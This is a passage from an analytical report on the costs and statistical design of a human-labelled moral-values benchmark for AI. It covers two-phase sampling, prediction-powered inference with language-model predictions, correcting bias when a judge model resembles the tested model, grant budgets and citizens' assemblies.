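If a reflective answer costs five times as much as a plain one, collecting plain answers as well is worthwhile only when the correlation between the two, ρ, exceeds about 0.75. Below that, it is better to collect only reflective answers, on fewer items.

| Reflective design | Cost per label | Share of items to follow up at ρ = 0.9 | Saving at ρ = 0.9 | Break-even ρ |
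|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, five items share an $80 briefing | $43 | – | none | 0.90 |
| Justified | $47 | 29% | 4% | 0.89 |
| Informed, $20 briefing per item | $87 | 22% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Informed, $80 briefing per item | $147 | 17% | 45% | 0.61 |

Two-phase sampling thus saves money mainly on briefings that are not shared. Written reasons cost too little for it to save much, and shared briefings cost even less.

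The break-even point doesn't apply to a benchmark that already has plain labels. The researcher has nothing to recoup, so any correlation helps.

### How closely plain and reflective labels agree

No published study appears to report ρ for moral items. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a retest correlation of .66, but that is between two ratings by the same person. Averaging over 100 people cancels most individual random errors, so ρ should be considerably higher than .66 unless reflection moves different items by very different amounts.

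The number of answers per item also limits ρ. Suppose the share who condemn the act averages 50 percent across items, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Even if reflection changed nothing, sampling error would limit the correlation between labels from two separate groups of 100 people to 0.97. With 25 people in each group the correlation would be 0.89, and with ten, 0.77, barely above the break-even point for a $20 briefing. If a benchmark had only contested items, and its labels had a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation for two groups of 100 would be only 0.81.

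The 50-vignette pilot suggested earlier for testing written reasons would also give a rough estimate of ρ for justified answers. If it found a correlation of 0.9, the true value would probably lie between 0.83 and 0.94. That is close enough for planning, because a wrong guess adds little to the cost. For example, with a cost ratio of five, a researcher who assumes ρ is 0.9 would follow up 22 percent of items. If ρ is really 0.8, the best share is 34 percent, but the researcher pays less than 5 percent too much for the precision achieved.

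### An average is all it corrects

Dana's vignette has a 78 percent chance of falling outside the subset, in which case it has only a plain label. Subtracting the average shift of 5 points from that label would be a mistake, because a briefing might make people 20 points more lenient toward Dana and have no effect on the next vignette. Two-phase sampling therefore can't supply reflective labels for training a model, or for listing the items on which a model departs from considered opinion.

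Comparisons between topics need a separate correction for each topic. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that a single pooled correction leaves a bias that more data can't remove. Suppose briefings make people 10 points harsher on landlords and 10 points more lenient toward tenants. If the benchmark has equal numbers of items about each, the pooled correction is zero, and the benchmark misses a 20-point change in the gap between how people judge the two groups.

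The same method can correct a model's score. The researcher calculates the model's gap from the plain label on every item and its gap from the reflective label on the subset, then adjusts the average gap. But the two sets of gaps may correlate much less than the labels do. If a model's answers differ from the plain labels with a standard deviation of 15 points, and reflection moves the labels by an unrelated 11 points, the absolute gaps correlate at only about 0.6. At that correlation, collecting plain answers costs more than it saves if a briefing costs $20, and only about breaks even if a briefing costs $80. A pilot should therefore measure ρ for the score the benchmark will report.

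### Spending reflection on contested items

Researchers can save more by using the plain answers to decide which items to follow up. In the textbook's version, two-phase sampling for stratification, they use the plain answers to sort all items into groups and then draw a random sample from each group. For a value benchmark, one group might contain the items on which 30 to 70 percent of people condemn the act, and the other might contain the items on which people mostly agree.

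Mozer recommends collecting more of the expensive labels where the prediction errors vary most, a rule the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Each group of items should get labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its errors. Suppose 150 of 500 items are contested, and the changes in their labels after reflection have a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with 5 points for the other 350. Of 108 reflective labels, 61 should then go to contested items and 47 to the rest. A sample spread evenly over the benchmark would need 143 labels for the same precision.

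The correction has to weight each group by its share of the benchmark. If reflection lowers the average by 6 points on contested items and 1 point on the others, the benchmark-wide shift is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1, or 2.5 points. Averaging the 108 observed shifts would give 3.8, because the sample overrepresents contested items.

A researcher who wants item labels as well as an average could collect reflective answers on all 150 contested items for about $13,000. Informed labels on all 500 items would cost $44,000.

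Twenty-five plain answers per item, rather than 100, are enough for sorting, since an evenly split item then has only a 4 percent chance of falling outside the 30–70 range. But small samples exaggerate agreement on some items by chance, and those items will look more divided when a new group answers, even without reflection. The correction allows for this, but researchers can't attribute the shift to reflection unless they also give some of the same items to a new group without a briefing.

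#### When everyone agrees and everyone is misinformed

No published study appears to have tested this kind of routing on moral items. Disagreement is a good guide to where people answer inconsistently, since nearly all the instability in the kidney study was on contested comparisons. But the participants in that study received no new facts between sessions. Routing by disagreement would miss items on which people agree because they share a false assumption, even though a briefing would change all their minds.

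Suppose 90 percent of people condemn a landlord for not mentioning a relief fund, because they assume it pays promptly. After a briefing explaining that the fund rejects nearly every applicant, perhaps only half would still condemn him. Researchers who brief respondents only on contested items would skip this one and report the 90 percent as a settled moral judgment.

A random audit of the agreed items protects against this. If one agreed item in 20 would shift sharply, an audit of 30 items has a 79 percent chance of including at least one, and an audit of 60 has a 95 percent chance. If an audit of 60 finds none, up to about 5 percent of agreed items could still shift sharply. Shifts this large can be detected with fewer than 100 answers per item. With 25 informed answers and a $20 briefing, each audited item costs $37, or about $2,200 for 60.

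When the audit finds a shift, the researcher can look for other items that depend on the same facts and brief people on those too. It would also help to ask a subject expert at the start which vignettes depend on a fact most people get wrong. The researcher should put those vignettes in a separate group and brief people on all of them. Mixing them into the random audit would make such errors look more common than they are.

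### Language models as the cheap measure

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses an AI model's predictions as the cheap measure and human answers to correct them. Machine learning researchers introduced it under that name in 2023, but Mozer shows that its basic formula is identical to the difference estimator, which dates from 1976. A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the predictions get and matches the regression estimator, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also notes.

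Model predictions cost so much less than plain answers that they can be less accurate and still be the better purchase. At the illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, putting a vignette to a model 100 times, with 1,000 tokens each time, costs 30 cents, compared with $17 for a plain label. In the 500-item example, the $18,000 spent on 500 plain and 108 informed labels would buy 207 informed labels if the predictions were free. Predictions that correlate with the informed labels at about 0.72 would then estimate the average of those 500 items as well as plain answers that correlate at 0.9.

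The correction is necessary even when the predictions seem accurate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which machine labels were 90 percent accurate. A statistical analysis that treated them as human labels was off by roughly 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. The results were this far off because the labeling errors were related to the variables under study.

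#### How many human answers it has saved

Most tests so far concern predictions about people rather than items. A model receives a person's age, education and other characteristics and predicts that person's answer. The gain depends on R², the share of the variation in answers that the predictions explain:

**effective sample size = number of human answers ÷ (1 − R²)**

An R² of 0.1 makes 100 answers as informative as 111, and an R² of 0.4 makes them as informative as 167. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the same relationship as a fractional reduction of about R² in the number of human answers needed. The formulas become less reliable with fewer than 20 human answers.

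The savings have been modest. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, the combination was as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. At that rate, 89 informed answers about Dana, with predictions added, would be as informative as 100 and save about $7. Hullman and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Krsteski and others that gained up to 14 percent on two large social surveys.

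Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested 83 opinion and health questions from two American surveys. Models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size by about 7 to 12 percent for estimates of averages. Language models increased it by less. The gains were generally larger for health questions than for opinion questions.

One reason is that individuals are hard to predict. Wei and Zhu describe a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict how they were doing at age 15. The best R² for any outcome was about 0.23. The retests also showed that people contradict themselves, and no model can predict the contradictions that are random.

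Predicting item labels should be easier, because each label averages over many people's answers, including their mistakes. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) used three language models to classify news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, then corrected the results with human labels. Judging by the paper's error figures, predictions from the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, replaced roughly 20 to 40 percent of the human labels, assuming error falls with the square root of the number of labels. This estimate is rough, and it is probably easier to predict whether a sentence states a fact or an opinion than to predict a moral judgment made after a briefing.

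Wang and Li also found that asking a model for probabilities rather than a single category reduced the number of human labels needed by a further 6 to 12 percent on the news sentences and protest reports, and by 0 to 6 percent on the comments. For Dana's vignette, the model should therefore estimate what percentage of people would condemn the notice, not just predict the majority verdict.

The closest evidence on ρ comes from experiments in social science. Hullman and colleagues describe two comparisons of the effects that language models predicted with those found in people, covering 156 and 70 experiments. The correlation was roughly 0.85 in one comparison, above the 0.72 needed in the example, and 0.5 in the other, below it. The models also overestimated effect sizes, but the slope in the regression estimator can correct for that.

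### When the benchmark judges a similar model

Using a language model to help measure human values seems circular if the benchmark then judges language models. Models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes, and a model compared with a similar model's predictions will seem to match human answers more closely than it does.

Suppose 70 percent of people condemn the act in a typical item, while the tested model and the model that predicts the missing labels both estimate 85 percent. The tested model is off by 15 points, but its error measured against the predictions is zero. If the researcher collects human labels for a fifth of the items and uses predictions for the rest, the average measured error is only 3 points.

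A random sample of human labels reveals the bias. On the sampled items, the tested model differs from the human labels by 15 points and from the predictions by zero, so the correction adds 15 points to its score. The algebra holds however wrong the predictions are, and whatever the reason. Hullman and colleagues point out that the corrected estimate stays valid even if the model has memorized some of the questions. No published study appears to have tested this with a judge and a closely related model, so the argument rests on the mathematics, which is simple and about fifty years old.

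The correction removes the bias, but here it doesn't reduce the number of reflective answers needed. If a model agrees with its relative on every item, the predicted gap is always zero and doesn't show where the real gaps are large. All the information about the model's score then comes from the human sample. To collect fewer reflective answers, a researcher needs predictions from a model unrelated to those under test, or plain answers from people.

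Each tested model also needs its own correction. A second, unrelated model that outputs 80 percent on the same items would be 10 points from the human labels and 5 from the predictions, so its correction would be 5 points, compared with 15 for the first model. If both models instead received the average correction of 10 points, the first would have an estimated gap of 10 and the second a gap of 15, which reverses their true order. Separate corrections need no extra human labels, because the same labels can be used for both models.

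The human sample can't correct errors it shares with the predictions, and Wang and Li note that the method can't repair systematic mistakes in the human labels. If respondents take their answers from a chatbot, or a related model wrote a slanted briefing, the bias enters the answers used to correct the predictions. Screening each answer is therefore more valuable in a small reflective sample than in a large plain one, because each answer affects the correction for the whole benchmark.

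The predictions also have to come from the same version of the model. Mozer warns that providers often update models without notice, so errors measured on one version may not apply to predictions from the next. The simplest precaution is to collect all the predictions at once from a fixed version, before anyone trains it on the human answers.

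## The bill for 1,000 and 10,000 items

A benchmark of 1,000 items with 100 answers each needs 100,000 usable answers. If nobody dropped out or failed a check, plain answers would cost about $15,600, and answers with a separate briefing for every item would cost about $60,400. The table adds the cost of dropouts, failed checks and preparing the briefings.

| Design, 1,000 items | Answers, no losses | Answers, with losses | Preparing briefings | Total | Sessions | Days |
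|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $15,600 | $17,300 | – | $17,300 | 3,300 | 2 |
| Plain, with a retest | $31,100 | $38,600 | – | $38,600 | 7,300 | 6 |
| Informed, five items per briefing | $24,400 | $27,200 | $16,000 | $43,200 | 5,600 | 4 |
| Justified | $42,200 | $46,900 | – | $46,900 | 9,300 | 7 |
| Informed, separate briefings | $60,400 | $67,200 | $80,000 | $147,200 | 13,900 | 11 |
| All three, five items per briefing | $102,200 | $126,900 | $16,000 | $142,900 | 24,800 | 19 |
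| All three, separate briefings | $174,200 | $216,300 | $80,000 | $296,300 | 41,400 | 31 |

In every row, 90 percent of people pass the checks in each wave, and 90 percent of those who pass the first wave return for the second. A briefing costs $80 to prepare, and sessions last 20 minutes. The number of days is based on the assumption that the benchmark attracts 2 percent of the time people spend on Prolific. Designs with a retest take up to a week longer because of the gap between the waves.

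Dropout and failed checks raise the cost of retests the most. At the rates seen in the week-long dilemma study, the retest would cost $44,100 instead of $38,600.

In the last two rows, people read the briefing and write a reason in both waves. Without the second briefing, someone who had forgotten the facts might seem to have changed their mind. Asking for reasons only in the second wave would save $36,600 in either row, but researchers would then have no first reason to compare with the second.

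Sharing briefings among items on the same topic saves more money than leaving out the reasons and the retest. With shared briefings, all three kinds of reflection together cost slightly less than separate briefings alone.

The totals leave out the time respondents spend on consent and instructions. Five minutes per session would cost $1.33, adding $4,400 to the plain benchmark and $18,500 to the one with separate briefings. Writing the vignettes, running the study and analyzing the results also cost money under any design.

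A benchmark of 10,000 items costs ten times as much, from $173,000 for plain answers to almost $3 million for all three with separate briefings. Each $80 briefing includes two hours of staff time, so 1,000 briefings take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. Respondents could read those 1,000 briefings and answer the items in 11 days. Preparing 10,000 separate briefings would take a team of ten about a year.

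### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for a benchmark of 1,000 items. A dash means the assumption does not affect the design.

| Assumption | Retest | Shared briefings | Reasons | Separate briefings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $38,600 | $43,200 | $46,900 | $147,200 |
| 25 answers per item | $9,700 | $22,800 | $11,700 | $96,800 |
| 400 answers per item | $154,500 | $124,600 | $187,700 | $348,600 |
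| Pay of $8 an hour | $25,700 | $34,100 | $31,300 | $124,800 |
| Pay of $16 an hour | $51,500 | $52,200 | $62,600 | $169,500 |
| Company fee | $41,400 | $45,100 | $50,300 | $152,000 |
| 68% pass the checks in each wave | $60,300 | $51,900 | $62,100 | $168,900 |
| 60% return for the second wave | $49,300 | – | – | – |
| 200-word briefings | – | $38,200 | – | $122,200 |
| 800-word briefings | – | $53,000 | – | $197,000 |
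| $20 to prepare a briefing | – | $31,200 | – | $87,200 |
| $200 to prepare a briefing | – | $67,200 | – | $267,200 |
| 30 seconds per reason | – | – | $32,100 | – |
| 2 minutes per reason | – | – | $76,500 | – |

The number of answers per item affects the cost most, and the cost of retests and reasons is proportional to it. With separate briefings, cutting the answers from 100 to 25 saves only a third, because the briefings are a fixed cost. A researcher who also spent only $20 on each briefing would pay $36,800, a quarter of the original price. But each item's label would then have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and nobody would have checked the briefings properly.

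For separate briefings, the next most important assumption is the preparation cost, which can be high if experts review each one. Recruiters have advertised AI training work for attorneys at $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). If two lawyers at that rate each spent 15 minutes reviewing every briefing, the cost per briefing would rise from $80 to $265, and the whole benchmark would cost $332,000.

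The time people take to write a reason also matters, and a pilot can measure it at low cost. The cost of retests depends more on how many respondents pass the checks than on how many return, because respondents have to pass twice. Paying the company fee instead of the academic fee raises the cost of the answers by only about 7 percent. A researcher who owes 20 percent VAT on the academic fee pays 5 percent more. Prolific charges nothing extra for a representative sample, so a better mix of respondents doesn't have to change these figures.

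### Reflective answers on a fifth of the items

Collecting plain answers on all 1,000 items and separately briefed answers on a random 200 costs $46,700, which is $100,000 less than briefing people on every item. Using all three kinds of reflection on the 200 items brings the total to $76,500, compared with $296,300 for using them on all 1,000.

Part of this saving comes from accepting a less precise result. If plain and informed labels correlate at 0.9, the margin of error of the benchmark's average is about a third wider than with 1,000 informed labels. A researcher could get the same margin from 568 informed labels alone, for $83,600. Compared with that, the plain answers save $37,000.

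Collecting plain answers on every item and written reasons on 200 saves practically nothing. It costs $26,700, while collecting written reasons on 568 items gives the same precision for $26,600.

### The price of a changed label

Reflective answers are worth paying for only if they change something. One way to judge them is the cost per changed label:

**cost per changed label = extra cost per item ÷ share of labels that reflection alters**

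Separate briefings cost about $45 more per item than plain answers, before losses and preparation. If the briefings change one label in ten, that is about $450 per changed label. Including losses and preparation raises the extra cost to $130 per item, or $1,300 per changed label.

The table includes losses and preparation. It leaves out the plain retest, which mainly measures how unstable people's answers are.

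| Share of labels altered | Shared briefings | Reasons | Separate briefings | All three, separate briefings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $520 | $590 | $2,600 | $5,600 |
| 10% | $260 | $300 | $1,300 | $2,800 |
| 30% | $90 | $100 | $430 | $930 |

The true share could be anywhere in this range or outside it, since no published study appears to have measured how many moral item labels change after reflection. The share also depends on what counts as a change. Suppose a label must move at least 10 percentage points to count, and that shifts across items are normally distributed around zero. About one label in 20 would then change if the standard deviation is 5 points, and nearly one in three if it is 10.

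The evidence on individuals doesn't show whether the labels would change. In the dilemma study, 14 percent of people switched sides, but the labels would have stayed the same if half of them had moved in each direction.

Reasons and briefings may also change very different shares of labels. Separate briefings add more than four times as much to the cost of an item as reasons do, so they cost less per changed label only if they change more than four times as many labels, which is quite possible. If reasons change only 2 percent of labels, each change costs $1,500, more than a change from separate briefings that change 10 percent.

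Counting chance differences as effects of reflection would make it look much more effective than it is. Two groups of 100 people, both giving plain answers, will differ by 10 points or more on about one in six evenly split items. A researcher who attributed all these differences to separate briefings would calculate a price of about $780 per changed label, even if the briefings had no effect. Collecting plain answers to the same items from a second group shows how many labels change by chance, and costs $17 per item.

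The price falls if researchers can predict which labels will change. If separate briefings changed the labels on a quarter of the contested items, briefing people only on contested items would cost $520 per changed label.

### Research grants

The average award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) was $260,362 in fiscal 2025, according to Monmouth University's *The National Science Foundation (Special Edition of The Grant Advocate)*, which takes the figure from NSF's financial report. The table compares this average with the totals above.

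| Design | 1,000 items | Share of an average award | 10,000 items | Number of average awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $17,300 | 7% | $173,000 | 0.7 |
| Plain, with a retest | $38,600 | 15% | $386,000 | 1.5 |
| Shared briefings | $43,200 | 17% | $432,000 | 1.7 |
| Separate briefings on a fifth | $46,700 | 18% | $467,000 | 1.8 |
| Reasons | $46,900 | 18% | $469,000 | 1.8 |
| All three, shared briefings | $142,900 | 55% | $1,429,000 | 5.5 |
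| Separate briefings | $147,200 | 57% | $1,472,000 | 5.7 |
| All three, separate briefings | $296,300 | 114% | $2,963,000 | 11.4 |

Grants also have to cover salaries and university overheads. If a quarter of the award is available for data, the researcher has $65,000. That pays for 1,000 items with a retest, shared briefings or reasons, or for 1,000 items with separate briefings on a fifth of them. It does not pay for separate briefings on all 1,000 items, or for 10,000 items of any kind.

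The average award of $260,362 is a rough guide, because NSF counts fellowships, conferences and equipment among its competitive awards as well as research projects. It may also be a yearly amount, since NSF's budget tables divide each award by its duration. If so, a three-year project would have about $781,000, and a quarter of that would cover 1,000 separately briefed items or 10,000 plain ones, but no reflective design with 10,000 items.

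A researcher testing a new method could apply for an NSF EAGER grant, which supports exploratory work. According to Monmouth University, the maximum is $400,000 over up to two years, including overheads. A quarter of that, $100,000, would still not pay for 1,000 separate briefings.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, give larger grants, averaging $675,426 per research project in fiscal 2025 (NIH, 2026). A benchmark on kidney allocation might qualify, and a quarter of an average grant, about $169,000, would cover 1,000 items with separate briefings.

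Most grant proposals are rejected, however. NSF's *Budget, Performance and Financial Reporting* lists 8,377 competitive awards from 43,532 proposals in fiscal 2025, or about one in five. At NIH, the success rate for research project grants fell from 18.5 percent to 13 percent in a year. A researcher may be able to pay for a $40,000 benchmark from an existing grant, without applying for a new one.

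### What AI developers spend

AI developers rarely publish what they spend on human data, but their suppliers' accounts give some idea. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91 percent came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. These figures come from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting on a financial document.

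Developers thus paid Mercor about $3.1 million a day. The most expensive benchmark in the table, which has 10,000 items with separate briefings, reasons and a retest, would also cost $3.1 million at Prolific's company fee. Mercor has several large competitors, so the industry's daily spending on human data would pay for more than one such benchmark.

The benchmark's cost is also small compared with other, less specific spending figures. OpenAI forecast that acquiring training data would cost it $500 million in one year, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The benchmark would add 0.6 percent to that sum, which may include licensed text as well as human answers. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of the data annotation industry*, which the data supplier Scale AI has promoted, estimates that the US market for data annotation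 was worth $2.7 billion to $5 billion in 2024.

Human answers are also cheap compared with computing. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $3.1 million would cover an hour and a half of that spending.

Developers spend much of their human-data money on expertise. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, who include doctors, lawyers and researchers with doctorates. The $67,200 that pays for 100,000 separately briefed answers would buy 168 hours of a lawyer's time at the rate PYMNTS reports. A value benchmark needs many ordinary people, so even a very large one is cheap by the standards of this market.

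A developer would run out of respondents before it ran out of money. At six items per session, about 229,000 people would have to start the first session of the $3.1 million design if each took part in only one pair of sessions. Prolific has 134,000 active American participants, so the developer would have to use several platforms or invite the same people back for further items.

### Citizens' assemblies

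Surveys with briefings and written reasons involve only mild reflection. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear evidence, question experts and discuss an issue for several days before making recommendations. *Frequently asked questions*, from Involve, a British charity that organizes such events, gives an indicative budget for a local assembly of about 50 people who meet for 32 hours. The items total £66,000 to £107,500, or £1,320 to £2,150 per person.

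Only £20,000 to £30,000 of this goes on the participants, including recruitment, travel and a gift of about £75 a day. Most of the rest pays for designing the event and for the facilitators who run the discussions. At Prolific's exchange rate of $12 for £9, an hour of one participant's time costs $55 to $90, compared with $16 for a survey respondent.

Larger assemblies can cost more per person. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000 for groups of 50 to 250. If the lowest figure is for the smallest group and the highest is for the largest, both cost £3,000 ($4,000) per person.

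American assemblies cost similar amounts. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* reports that an assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, received $300,000 in private funding, and that Boulder, Colorado, pays each participant a $1,000 stipend. The stipend alone would pay for 62 hours of a survey respondent's time.

These events usually consider one issue, whereas a benchmark has hundreds. Suppose a 50-person assembly spent an hour on each vignette and covered 32. Each vignette would cost between $2,750 and $4,480, compared with $296 per vignette for a survey with separate briefings, reasons and a retest. The survey would also collect twice as many answers per item. At the assembly's price, 1,000 items would cost between $2.8 million and $4.5 million.

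An assembly could still be useful as a check on the survey. Researchers could give both groups the same 32 random vignettes from the benchmark and see whether briefings and written reasons move opinion in the same direction as a long discussion with experts present. Fifty people are too few to give a precise label for any one vignette, and they influence one another, so the comparison would have to use the average shift across the vignettes. It would cost $88,000 to $143,000, or 60 to 97 percent of the price of separate briefings for all 1,000 items.
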